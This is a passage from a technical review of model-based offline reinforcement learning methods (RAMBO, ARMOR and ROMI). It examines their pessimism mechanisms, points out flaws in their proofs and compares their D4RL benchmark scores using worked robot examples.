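Suppose the critic can assign a value to each pair independently. Let ρ be a pair's share of the simulated rollouts, d its share of the recorded data and d_f its share of the training batches. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

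Q(s, a) = target − β(ρ − d)/d_f.

COMBO therefore acts much like a reward penalty that depends on how much more often a state-action pair occurs in rollouts than in the data. If the batches are half recorded and half simulated from the same rollouts, a pair that never occurs in the data is penalized by 2β, regardless of how well the model predicts its outcome. In RAMBO, the reduction in value depends on how bad an outcome the adversary can find.

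The comparison uses a problem with a single decision. The agent picks an action between −1 and 1 and receives a reward, and the episode ends. The data cover four narrow ranges of actions:

| Recorded actions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| −0.75 to −0.70 | 1.00 |
| −0.15 to −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 1.50 |

Rewards within these ranges vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Slightly beyond each range, the reward drops to exactly 0.5. (Both the paper and Rigter's thesis print the first range as −0.75 to 0.7. This is almost certainly a missing minus sign, since that range would include two of the others.)

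Over 20 runs, RAMBO's policies earned 1.49 on average (standard deviation 0.05) and COMBO's earned 1.41 (standard deviation 0.12). The best possible average is 1.50. These figures are what we would expect if COMBO settled on the second-best range in seven of the 20 runs and RAMBO in one, although Rigter and colleagues don't give this count.

The paper's explanation is that COMBO lowers the values of unrecorded actions from the start, which leaves valleys between the recorded ranges. A policy that improves by small gradient steps can get stuck on the peak at 0.10 to 0.15, because every step away from it looks worse. RAMBO starts from the maximum-likelihood model, which overestimates the actions in between. After five iterations, the critic still overestimated the unrecorded actions. After 50, the adversary had lowered their values, and the policy had settled on the best recorded range.

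The plots of the critic's values support this explanation, but the example is small and Rigter and colleagues designed it to expose the problem. They suggest that the same effect may help explain RAMBO's results on the robots. The advantage also comes from adding pessimism gradually rather than from the adversary, so COMBO could presumably gain it by raising β over training. Rigter and colleagues propose gradual pessimism for other algorithms too. Because of the early optimism, RAMBO may need more iterations to find a good policy, and a policy from an early iteration might be exploiting the model.

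In a second example, the adversary stops the policy from exploiting the model. The data cover only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, where larger actions earn more. Without an adversary, the maximum-likelihood model predicted that an action near 1 was best, and the policy chose it. After 15 iterations of RAMBO, the model still fitted the recorded actions but predicted bad outcomes beyond them, and the policy chose about 0.3. Both examples used an adversarial weight λ of 0.03, 100 times the weight for the robots, where training lasted 2,000 iterations. This fits the interpretation of λ as a speed.

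### Benchmark results

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on the 12 D4RL datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They also used six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. The table shows total normalised scores as of 2022. CQL, which COMBO builds on, and IQL do not use a model.

| Method | 12 MuJoCo datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
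|---|---|---|
| RAMBO, best of three settings | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings selected offline | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| RAMBO without adversarial updates | 694.4 | 45.8 |
| MOReL | 773.0 | 0.0 |
| COMBO | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| MOPO | 413.4 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 767.4 | 303.6 |
| IQL | no full total | 378.0 |

RAMBO had the highest MuJoCo total because of its results on the medium and medium-replay datasets. On the three medium-expert datasets it totalled 245.3, including only 68.3 on Walker2d, compared with 307.0 for CQL and 297.2 for COMBO. Rigter and colleagues consider this less of a concern because imitating the best recorded trajectories works well on such data. But the result raises doubts about how closely RAMBO follows its theory in practice. These datasets cover expert behaviour well, so with enough data, an exact solution of the maximin problem should perform close to expert level.

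The baseline scores come from other papers, so the comparison between methods is less controlled than the one between versions of RAMBO. For example, the scores for MOPO, COMBO and CQL on the MuJoCo robots come from a paper that reran those methods on newer versions of the datasets.

The headline figure also depends on testing in the real environment. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings: two-step rollouts with λ = 0.0003, five-step rollouts with λ = 0.0003, and five-step rollouts with λ = 0. They ran each setting five times and reported the one that scored best in the real environment. They point out that most model-based offline papers did the same. COMBO instead chose its settings without such tests, by looking for the lowest value of the bracketed part of the β term.

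Rigter and colleagues selected settings offline by adding the critic's average value at the end of training to the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations, then choosing the setting with the lowest sum. They ran that setting five more times. The resulting total of 785.5 is the fairer figure for an offline method. Its lead of 12.5 points over MOReL is small, given a standard deviation of 40.4 across runs.

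Picking the best of three settings seems to have done little to inflate the original scores, although it can favour lucky runs. On the six of the 12 datasets where both selection methods chose the same setting, the original runs totalled 512.9 and the new runs 519.0. The entire drop came from the other six datasets, where the offline rule chose a different setting.

The offline rule also made some correct choices by very small margins. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, it preferred a setting that scored 96.6 over one that scored 36.7, but the sums it compared were 262.4 and 263.4. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, settings that scored 83.3 and 36.4 had sums of 342.8 and 344.1. Rigter and colleagues conclude that their rule can choose suitable settings reliably, but these margins are too small to support much confidence. The margins also show that the critic's values may give almost no warning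 of a bad policy.

### How much the adversary contributes

In the ablation, which removes the adversarial updates to measure their effect, the MuJoCo total fell from 826.2 to 694.4. Rigter and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is crucial to RAMBO's performance. However, the higher total comes from a version with settings chosen separately for each dataset, while the ablation always uses λ = 0. On four of the 12 datasets (HalfCheetah random and Walker2d random, medium and medium-replay), the best setting already had λ = 0, so the higher-scoring version had no adversary there either. Without the option of turning the adversary off, its total would have been about 41 points lower.

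The five-step rollout results give a more even comparison because only the adversarial weight differs. Each cell lists the score for λ = 0.0003, then for λ = 0.

| Dataset | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 38.2 / 40.0 | 21.3 / 15.1 | 0.2 / 11.5 |
| medium | 77.6 / 75.5 | 92.8 / 47.5 | 76.8 / 86.9 |
| medium-replay | 68.9 / 64.7 | 93.5 / 36.7 | 62.1 / 85.0 |
| medium-expert | 93.7 / 92.9 | 83.3 / 77.6 | 31.7 / 50.8 |

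The totals are 740.1 with the adversary and 684.2 without it, a gain of 56 points instead of 132. Scores rose by a total of 102 points on two Hopper datasets, medium and medium-replay, and fell by a net 46 points across the other ten. The adversary made almost no difference on HalfCheetah and lowered the score on every Walker2d dataset.

With five runs per setting, some of these differences could be due to chance. The medium-expert scores for Walker2d had standard deviations of about 50 or more. But the gain on Hopper's medium-replay dataset and the loss on Walker2d's medium dataset are both far larger than the variation between runs. The adversary evidently prevented a serious failure in some cases and did harm in at least one other. Rigter and colleagues recognise that training without it works best on some datasets, and they suggest research into which problems don't need it.

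Even without the adversary, RAMBO scored far higher than the MOPO results in the comparison. This version still had short rollouts, an ensemble, a policy initialised by imitation, and recorded transitions in every batch, any of which may limit exploitation. Imitation seems to contribute little, since starting from a random policy lowered the full method's total only from 826.2 to 812.4. Rigter and colleagues didn't remove the other components one at a time. They also reported real scores rather than the gap between simulated and real value, so the robot results give only indirect evidence about exploitation.

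With two-step rollouts and the adversary on, the critic's values diverged on Walker2d's random dataset and Hopper's medium dataset. The same adversary weight gave RAMBO's best score on that Hopper dataset when the rollouts had five steps. An offline user would notice the divergence, but this sensitivity makes it hard to choose a setting in advance.

On AntMaze, the evidence for the adversary is even weaker. The best setting had no adversary (λ = 0) on four of the six datasets, although on one of them all three settings scored zero. With five-step rollouts, the total score was 35.0 with the adversary and 45.8 without it. RAMBO's headline total of 67.0 exceeds the total without an adversary only because of the simplest maze, where the adversary raised the score from 3.8 to 25.0. IQL's total was more than five times RAMBO's.

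Earlier work attributed the failure of model-based methods on AntMaze to overly aggressive policies that run into walls. Rigter observes in his thesis that a worst-case model should prevent this, and suggests that it didn't because the adversary may be too slow. AntMaze has more than 50 state and action dimensions, compared with about 20 for the other robots, so the adversary has to make the model pessimistic about a much larger space. He proposes checking whether the policy's trajectories leave the region the data cover.

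## ARMOR: worst case relative to a reference policy

Offline learning often has to improve on a controller already in use, such as a hand-engineered driving rule. Its operators most need to know that the new policy won't be worse. The maximin problem guarantees this only if the data cover what the controller does, and RAMBO doesn't guarantee it at all, because both use only the learned policy's own value in a bad model. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the learned policy with a reference policy, π_ref, in the same model. This method is called ARMOR, and its theory first appeared in *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022).

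Let the gap be the difference between the two policies' values in model m:

Δ(π, m) = Ĵ(π, m) − Ĵ(π_ref, m).

ARMOR looks for the policy π̂ that maximizes the smallest gap over the uncertainty set. The set contains every model whose fitting loss on the data is within α of the lowest possible loss. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions plus a squared error for the predicted rewards. A larger α admits more models, which makes the learner more pessimistic.

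The adversary can lower the gap by making π look worse or π_ref look better, but a model error that affects both policies equally cancels out. This is relative pessimism, whereas the maximin problem and RAMBO use absolute pessimism. Relative pessimism comes from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2022), which presents a model-free method called ATAC. ATAC trains a critic to find values consistent with the data under which the learned policy does worse than the policy that collected the data. Its guarantee applies only to the data-collecting policy, while ARMOR allows any reference policy.

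### Why the learned policy can't be worse

Write Δ_w(π) for a policy's smallest gap over the set. The reference has a gap of zero to itself in every model, so Δ_w(π_ref) = 0. If the real environment m\* is in the set, then

J(π̂) − J(π_ref) = Δ(π̂, m\*) ≥ Δ_w(π̂) ≥ Δ_w(π_ref) = 0.

The second inequality holds because π̂ maximizes Δ_w.

This argument works for any α large enough for the set to include the real environment. A larger set can lower the worst-case gap of other policies, but the reference's stays at zero, so too much pessimism can limit improvement over the reference but can't make the learned policy worse than it. Under absolute pessimism, a larger set lowers some policies' values more than others, which can change their ranking and make the learner replace a good controller with a worse one. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that α is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,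 if it is at least a constant times ln(|M|/δ). For the transitions, they use the same likelihood-ratio argument that works for CPPO-LR with a finite class, so their result doesn't depend on the disputed lemmas.

The data also don't have to cover the reference policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of five cells. The agent starts in the middle cell. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1, and the rightmost gives 1. Every recorded trajectory goes left, but the reference goes right. In some models that fit the data, the reference earns a high reward and any policy that goes left earns less. The learner can avoid a negative gap in every model only by copying the reference, so it goes right, where it has no data.

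The proof requires that the reference belongs to the policy class, that the real environment is in the uncertainty set, and that π̂ solves the problem exactly. As with the maximin problem, the second condition fails on the D4RL robots, and a weak adversary is more dangerous than an imperfect policy search. The reference's gap is zero in any model, so a weak adversary can't change it, but it can leave the estimates for other policies too high. Training will then leave the reference for a policy that is worse in the real environment. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak.

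With a well-chosen α, ARMOR also has a guarantee against any other policy π. The shortfall J(π) − J(π̂) is at most of order

( √C(π) + √C(π_ref) ) × V_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(|M|/δ)/n ),

where C is the coverage coefficient. If the reference is the policy that collected the data, C(π_ref) is 1 and the result nearly matches Uehara and Sun's. If the data don't cover the reference, C(π_ref) can be infinite, which leaves only the promise of being no worse than the reference.

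### A two-action example

The robot again has 9,900 recorded steps and 100 recorded hops, but this time it cannot leap. The estimated probability of staying upright is 0.60 for a step and 0.75 for a hop, and the shared budget is ξ = 0.0004. Suppose the existing controller always hops, and the true probability of staying upright after a hop is also 0.75.

To make stepping look as bad as possible next to hopping, the adversary lowers the value of a step and raises that of a hop. Together the two changes can reach

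√( 0.0004 × (1/0.99 + 1/0.01) ) ≈ 0.20,

which gives stepping a worst-case gap of 0.60 − 0.75 − 0.20 = −0.35.

| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case gap to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Always step | 0.58 | −0.35 |
| Always hop | 0.55 | 0 |

Absolute planning abandons the controller for a mix that hops only about 12 per cent of the time and actually earns about 0.62. Relative planning always hops, whatever the value of ξ, because any share of steps makes the worst-case gap negative. Absolute planning hops every time only when ξ is below about 0.0002.

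Now suppose the controller always steps. With ξ = 0.0004, hopping has a worst-case gap of 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the robot keeps stepping under relative planning. With ξ = 0.0002, the adversary can shift the difference by only 0.14, so the robot switches to hopping, with a guaranteed gain of about 0.01. Both settings are safe as long as the real environment is in the set.

### An earlier version and its computational cost

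Seven years before ARMOR, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) used the same objective and safety proof for environments with a finite table of states. One of its examples shows the benefit of evaluating both policies in the same model. The existing policy's return is either −10 or 10, depending on an uncertain transition, and a new policy's return is 1 higher in either case. A standard safety test rejects the new policy because its worst return, −9, does not exceed the existing policy's best return, 10. The relative objective accepts it because the gap is 1 in every model.

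Petrik and colleagues also proved that the relative problem is NP-hard, even when the adversary has a separate limit for each state and action. In that case, dynamic programming solves the absolute problem efficiently, but it fails on the relative problem because the same model applies to both policies. A transition that leads to a bad state hurts both policies, and whether it widens the gap between them depends on how often each one gets there. Even finding the worst model for a single fixed policy is NP-hard in the relative problem.

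The best policy may also have to be random. In another example, no deterministic policy guarantees any gain, but choosing between two actions by a fair coin toss guarantees a gain of ½.

The practical method assumes that the model makes no errors on the reference policy's actions. The reference policy then has the same value in every model, so maximising the worst-case improvement over it reduces to maximising worst-case return. On a small grid problem with few samples, this method improved on the reference policy, while a policy optimised in the fitted model could be much worse than it.

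### The model, critic and actor losses

ARMOR's practical algorithm trains a single model network, two critics and a policy. The critic f(s, a) estimates the learned policy's value in the model. If f is exact, the average of f(s, π) − f(s, π_ref) over the states that the reference visits in the model equals (1 − γ)Δ(π, m). The model and critics jointly minimize

average[ f(s, π) − f(s, π_ref) ] + β( B + νL ),

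and the actor maximizes the bracketed difference, using one of the critics. Here L is the model's fitting loss on recorded transitions. B is the average squared difference between f(s, a) and r + γf(s′, π), with r and s′ predicted by the model, so it measures how far the critic is from being consistent with the model. A larger β makes the adversary weaker. (Bhardwaj and colleagues write ν as λ, but it acts in the opposite direction to RAMBO's adversarial weight.)

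The first term trains only the critics and affects the model indirectly, through B. Suppose the model predicts that a lurch leads to a posture worth 80, but the critic has lowered its value for the lurch to 40. Training can reduce this mismatch by making the model predict a worse posture or a lower reward, though L limits how far these predictions can shift where there are data. RAMBO instead applies the gradient of the policy's value directly to the model.

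ARMOR first trains the model on the data. Each iteration then updates the model and critics, followed by the policy. The policy's learning rate is a thousandth of theirs, so the adversary can adapt to each small change in the policy. The algorithm rolls out both the learned and the reference policy from recorded states and stores the simulated states. These rollouts can last a full episode, while RAMBO's stop after two or five steps.

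The losses replace the limit α with fixed weights, and this weakens the guarantee even if both players solve their problems exactly. For any policy, the adversary could always choose the real environment and the policy's real value function, for which B is zero. Comparing its actual choice with that option gives

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) − βνF/(1 − γ),

where F is the amount by which the real environment's fitting loss exceeds the lowest in the class. The possible loss therefore grows with β. If ν is zero, the data no longer constrain the model and the safest policy is to copy the reference. On three expert datasets this version scored within 1 point of plain imitation.

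In practice, the players take only a limited number of gradient steps, and the averages are over a mixture of recorded and simulated states rather than the states the reference policy visits.

### Results with an imitation policy as the reference

Bhardwaj and colleagues first used ARMOR as an ordinary offline method, with a reference policy that imitates the recorded actions. The table gives total normalised scores for the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets of the three D4RL robots. ARMOR's scores are averages over four runs, and the scores for other methods come from earlier papers.

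| Method | Total over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| ATAC | 792.4 |
| ARMOR | 788.6 |
| ARMOR without adversarial model training | 762.3 |
| RAMBO | 753.1 |
| COMBO | 738.3 |
| IQL | 692.6 |
| MOReL | 656.5 |
| CQL | 605.0 |
| MOPO | 379.3 |

ARMOR's lead over RAMBO comes entirely from Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, where it scored 112.2 and RAMBO scored 68.3. RAMBO was well ahead on HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay datasets, and Bhardwaj and colleagues think this may be due to RAMBO's much larger computing budget. ARMOR has the practical advantage of needing only one model network, since an ensemble of large world models would take a lot of compute.

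Learning a model doesn't seem to have given ARMOR an advantage over ATAC, which doesn't learn one. On 12 further datasets for a simulated robot hand, ARMOR's scores totalled 559 and ATAC's totalled 568.

In the version without adversarial model training, B no longer affects the model, which learns only to fit the data. The total score fell by just 26 points, and more than half of the drop came from Hopper's medium-replay dataset, where scores varied widely between runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this version surprisingly good and suggest that the adversarial critics protect it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for relative pessimism than for an adversarial model.

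### Results with a reference outside the data

The more distinctive test used reference policies whose actions were not in the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a reference to imitate expert data, then gave ARMOR only weaker data. For the three robots, they used the medium and medium-replay datasets. For the robot hand, they used eight datasets of human demonstrations or imitations of them. They varied β and kept the other settings fixed. The learned policy added a correction to the reference's action.

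On all 14 datasets, ARMOR was no worse than the expert reference policy over a range of β, judged by whether the confidence intervals overlapped. It was clearly better on five. The expert reference was better than the policy ARMOR had learned using an imitation reference on 12 datasets, so access to it was valuable.

This is encouraging, but overlapping intervals are a lenient criterion, because noisy results meet it more easily. The correction also makes it easy to stay near the reference. In another test, Bhardwaj and colleagues initialised an ordinary policy by training it to copy the reference's actions on recorded states. This policy still matched the reference on Hopper, Walker2d and the hand's hammer task, but could be far worse on other tasks. An exact solution would be safe wherever training started, so the safety in these experiments depends a good deal on the form of the policy.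 Using that form with the imitation reference also lowered the total over the nine robot datasets from 788.6 to 601.9.

There appears to be no independent replication of these results. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) compares its method with ARMOR but takes ARMOR's scores from the original paper. Later work has mostly extended the theory around ARMOR. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies offline data that record only the total reward of each trajectory, and notes that pessimism can still work if the learner fits a separate reward model for each policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves improvement guarantees for online learning with a world model by keeping each new policy close to the current one, which in effect serves as the reference.

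### The choice of reference

A guarantee of doing no worse than the reference policy is of little use if that policy is bad. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two weak references on the six medium and medium-replay datasets. One imitated random data, and the other picked either the smallest or the largest action at random. Both scored between about −1 and 1. The table shows ARMOR's best score over ten values of β for each weak reference, next to its score with the imitation reference.

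| Dataset | Random reference | Smallest-or-largest reference | Imitation reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 40.8 | 37.0 | 101.4 |
| Walker2d medium | 23.6 | 55.9 | 90.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 1.2 | 19.1 | 54.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 57.6 | 79.5 | 97.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 16.6 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 8.2 | 17.6 | 50.5 |

ARMOR usually improved on the weak references, often by a lot, but it did much worse with them than with the imitation reference on the same data. Differences in how training started may explain part of the gap.

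Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that ARMOR can't guarantee any improvement over a reference policy that is optimal in at least one model in the uncertainty set. No other policy can do better in that model, so the worst-case improvement can't be positive. The maximum-likelihood model is in the set, so this applies even to a reference policy that is optimal in that model because it exploits the model's errors.

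Suppose again that the robot can leap. A leap has a value of 0.95 under the maximum-likelihood model, with no data on leaping to support it, and the reference policy always leaps. In reality, every leap may end in a fall. The robot keeps leaping under relative planning because leaping is better than stepping in some models in the set. Under absolute planning it would step, since a step is worth at least 0.58 in every model. Relative pessimism prevents the learner from exploiting model errors in new ways, but it may preserve any exploitation already present in the reference policy.

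Bhardwaj and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. They argue that when the data don't determine which model is right, the designer has to choose what to guarantee, and does so by choosing the reference policy. This is reasonable for a controller already in service, because its operators can measure its real return and ARMOR then guarantees at least that much. The argument is less convincing for a reference policy that nobody has run.

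Even a known average return doesn't show that a policy avoids dangerous states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) notes that guarantees of improvement over a baseline assume that the baseline is safe. The paper adds a shield, which uses the dataset and a list of safe and unsafe states to restrict the policy to actions that are safe with high probability. In the experiments, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

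## ROMI: controlling how pessimistic the model becomes

RAMBO's adversarial weight λ mainly sets how fast the model becomes pessimistic, not where it stops. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues argue in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) that this makes RAMBO unstable and hard to control. Their alternative, ROMI, gives each prediction a target value that depends on a chosen distance ξ, so that a larger ξ makes the model more pessimistic. (An unrelated method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-Based Imagination* has the same name.)

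### RAMBO with larger adversarial weights

Qiao and colleagues reran RAMBO on nine D4RL datasets with adversarial weights of 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, the three smallest weights gave nearly the same critic values, while the two largest drove the values far below zero. At 0.1, the adversarial gradient also exploded, making the model updates so large that training broke down.

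The full set of nine datasets showed the same pattern. Weights up to 0.005 had almost no effect on the critic's values or the scores, but 0.05 and 0.1 made the values diverge and the scores collapse. Gradients exploded on two datasets at 0.05 (Hopper medium-replay and medium-expert) and on seven at 0.1.

This is good evidence that large weights are dangerous, but it doesn't show that RAMBO has no useful setting, because the experiment tested no weights between 0.005 and 0.05, where the behaviour changes. The finding about small weights also conflicts with the original results. When Rigter and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.0003 with five-step rollouts, the scores on two Hopper datasets rose sharply. The rerun used a different implementation and 1 million training steps instead of 2 million, and either difference might explain the conflict.

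Qiao and colleagues give two explanations for the instability. The first is that λ replaces a Lagrange multiplier, which should change during training, so a fixed λ can't control the degree of pessimism precisely. This agrees with the example of steps and hops, where no single weight reproduced both worst cases.

The second explanation is that the model gradient pushes predictions towards regions where the value drops sharply. This probably explains the direction of the updates better than their size. RAMBO rescales the advantages in each batch to the same spread, so a steep drop alone shouldn't make an update larger. A shrinking standard deviation in the model's predictions could make updates larger, because the gradient of a normal distribution's log-probability grows as the distribution narrows. Qiao and colleagues didn't test either explanation separately, for instance by letting λ adapt.

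### A pessimistic target for each prediction

ROMI builds on value-aware model learning, which Qiao and colleagues take from Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), among others. Ordinary training penalises a wrong prediction whether or not the error matters to the policy. Value-aware training compares the critic's value for the predicted next state with its value for the recorded next state, so, as with MOBILE's penalty, an error that doesn't change the value isn't penalised.

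ROMI lowers the target. For each recorded transition (s, a, s′), it draws ten random states within distance ξ of s′ and finds the lowest value the critic gives to any of them. The loss is

average( E[V(ŝ)] − lowest V(s̃) among the ten states )²,

where ŝ is the model's prediction for s and a. Suppose a lurch left the robot tilting by 5 degrees, in a posture worth 80. If ξ is 3 degrees and the value falls steadily to 71 at a tilt of 8 degrees, the target is a little above 71. A model that predicts a posture worth only 40 has a large loss, so training raises the value of its prediction again. RAMBO's adversarial term has no such stopping point, because a lower value always reduces its loss.

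Sampling ten random states is a weak way to find the worst one. In HalfCheetah, where the state has 17 dimensions, the lowest value among ten samples captures on average only about a third of the largest possible drop, assuming that the value falls at a constant rate in one direction and the samples are spread evenly over the ball around s′. Using 20 or 30 states changed the average score over six datasets by less than 1 point, so the practical algorithm doesn't seem to need a better search. But because the search usually misses the worst state, the target is less pessimistic than ξ implies.

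The loss also covers only recorded actions. Qiao and colleagues first derive a version that covers the learned policy's own actions, but reject it because the uncertainty set doesn't limit the model's predictions for unrecorded actions, so the values of those actions could become arbitrarily low. They blame RAMBO's excessive pessimism on essentially the same problem. However, the robot in the maximin example avoided leaping because the model was free to predict bad outcomes for unrecorded actions. ROMI has no loss term for unrecorded leaps, so its pessimism about them depends on how the network generalises from steps and hops, and the model might predict that a leap is safe.

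### The two-level update

Many different postures can have a value of 71, and some may be impossible for the robot to reach. A model trained only on the value loss can predict any of them, and its next prediction then starts from a state far from the real one. ROMI therefore keeps training the model to predict the recorded next states, but gives some transitions more weight than others. A second network sets these weights, and the pessimistic loss trains only this network.

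Training begins with 50 passes through the data to fit an ensemble of seven networks by maximum likelihood. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Generate rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states, and update the actor and critic on equal parts recorded and simulated data.
2. Hold the weighting network fixed and take one gradient step to increase the model's weighted log-likelihood on the recorded transitions (the inner level).
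3. Calculate the pessimistic loss of the updated model, work out how a change in each weight would have affected it, and take one gradient step on the weighting network (the outer level).

The third step follows from the chain rule. Let L be the pessimistic loss and β the model's learning rate. Raising the weight w of one transition in step 2 would have moved the model's parameters by an extra β∇log m(s′ | s, a), so

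dL/dw = β ∇L · ∇log m(s′ | s, a).

If fitting a transition more closely makes the model more suitably pessimistic, this derivative is negative and the weight rises. (The printed formula has the opposite sign because the derivation omits the minus sign in front of the log-likelihood. Automatic differentiation, which Qiao and colleagues say they use, would avoid the error.)

The weighting network acts as the leader and the model as the follower. Although the method's full name refers to implicit differentiation, the calculation covers only the follower's latest training step. This avoids the large matrix of second derivatives in the full Stackelberg gradient, but leaves out how earlier weights affected the model.

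ROMI restricts the weights to between 0.5 and 2, which limits how pessimistic the model can become. Suppose the data contain two nearly identical lurches that ended at tilts of 4 and 8 degrees. With equal weights, the model predicts an average tilt of 6 degrees. With weights of 0.5 and 2, it predicts

(0.5 × 4 + 2 × 8)/2.5 = 7.2 degrees.

No value of ξ can raise the prediction further.

In a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, the limit is even tighter in principle. Each state-action pair has only one possible next state, so a network flexible enough to fit every recorded transition has the same best fit under any positive weights. Any pessimism about the recorded transitions must come from incomplete training or limited capacity. The target may still influence predictions outside the recorded data, but the loss doesn't determine how.

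### Average distance and maximum distance

Qiao and colleagues claim that ξ precisely measures how pessimistic the model is. They base this on an uncertainty set that contains every model whose Wasserstein distance from the maximum-likelihood model, averaged over the dataset, is at most ξ. Their Proposition 4.1 states that, for a given state and action,

lowest E[V(s′)] over the models in the set = E[ lowest V(ŝ) within distance ξ of s′ ],

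where s′ on the right comes from the maximum-likelihood model. The left side limits an average distance, while the right side limits how far each possible next state can move. The two are not equal in general.

The two sides can give different values. Suppose the maximum-likelihood model predicts that a lurch will leave the robot tilted at exactly 5 degrees, and that every posture is worth 80 until the tilt reaches 20 degrees, when the robot falls and earns nothing more. With ξ = 1.5 degrees, the right side covers only states within 1.5 degrees of the prediction, which are all worth 80. On the left, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability by 15 degrees, to the point where the robot falls. The average distance is still 1.5 degrees, but the lurch is worth only 72. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) contains a similar construction, in which a share 1/n of the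 probability moves n times the allowed average distance.

The right side is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case value, but protecting against model exploitation requires a lower bound. Suppose one lurch in ten ends in a fall in the real environment. That environment satisfies the distance limit, and the lurch is worth 72 in it, but ROMI's target is 80.

Averaging over the dataset widens the gap. If 100 state-action pairs occur equally often, the adversary can leave the predictions for 99 of them unchanged and move the prediction for the remaining pair by an average of 150 degrees, which makes the lurch worthless.

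The proof in the appendix drops the average over the dataset at the start, as if each state-action pair had its own limit. It then replaces that limit with a price μ per unit of distance, which turns the left side into

maximum over μ ≥ 0 of { E[ lowest V(ŝ) + μd(ŝ, s′) over all ŝ ] − μξ }.

This step is standard. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) gives the corresponding result for the largest expected loss, also with a single multiplier. In the lurch example, the best multiplier is 80/15 per degree, and the formula gives 72.

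The error is in the last step, which asserts that the same formula is the dual of the right side. A separate limit on each possible next state would require a separate multiplier for each. Even when only one next state is possible, as in the lurch example, the two sides may differ unless the value function has a suitable shape, such as convexity. Convexity is not enough when several next states are possible, because the adversary can use more of the allowed distance where the value falls fastest. The proof assumes neither convexity nor a single possible next state.

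In *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) had earlier derived the same reduction, but only for one sampled next state and a convex value function. They warned that it might not hold in random environments, where a small probability of reaching a distant state may add little to the Wasserstein distance. In *MICRO*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the reduction in offline learning without assuming convexity.

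The proposition holds if the uncertainty set is changed so that no possible next state can move by more than ξ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the corresponding equality for a set of this kind. If the search for the lowest value is exact, ROMI's target is therefore a correct worst case over this changed set of models, which excludes a rare fall far from the predicted posture.

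On the D4RL robots, this exclusion matters less, because each state and action leads to a single true next state. But the target is then guaranteed to be a lower bound only if ξ is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action in question. MOPO's theorem also needs a bound on the error everywhere, so ROMI is no better justified on this point than a reward penalty.

A further proposition bounds how far the learned value can exceed the true value. Let ε₁ be the largest gap, over simulated state-action pairs, between the expected next value under the trained model and the pessimistic target. The claimed bound is γε₁/(1 − γ), or 99ε₁ for γ = 0.99. However, the "true" value in the proof is the value under the maximum-likelihood model, not the real environment, so the bound doesn't limit exploitation of errors that the maximum-likelihood model already contains. The paper also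 bounds ε₁ by a quantity that grows with ξ, so the bound on overestimation becomes looser as the target becomes more pessimistic.

The paper's convergence result requires learning rates of at least c₂/√K and at most c₁/K over K training steps, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. No learning rate meets both conditions once K exceeds (c₁/c₂)², so the result doesn't cover arbitrarily long training.

### Comparison with RAMBO

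Despite the problems with its theory, ROMI did much better than RAMBO on the benchmarks. Its normalised scores on the 12 D4RL robot datasets totalled 953.5, compared with 804.1 for RAMBO. It scored higher on 11 datasets and tied on the other. Each cell gives ROMI's score and then RAMBO's, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 38.4 / 29.5 | 31.7 / 23.9 | 22.4 / 0.0 |
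| medium | 76.2 / 76.2 | 105.0 / 95.2 | 93.6 / 83.9 |
| medium-replay | 70.7 / 69.7 | 102.0 / 77.2 | 85.2 / 81.2 |
| medium-expert | 104.5 / 93.9 | 110.5 / 99.7 | 113.3 / 73.7 |

Qiao and colleagues ran both methods for 1 million steps, so this comparison is more controlled than one with scores from earlier papers, but it may still favour ROMI. RAMBO had half its original training time. With its original total of 826.2, ROMI's lead would shrink from 149 points to 127. For each dataset, they also tuned ξ over four values and the rollout length over two, and kept the ξ that performed best. They don't describe a similar search for RAMBO.

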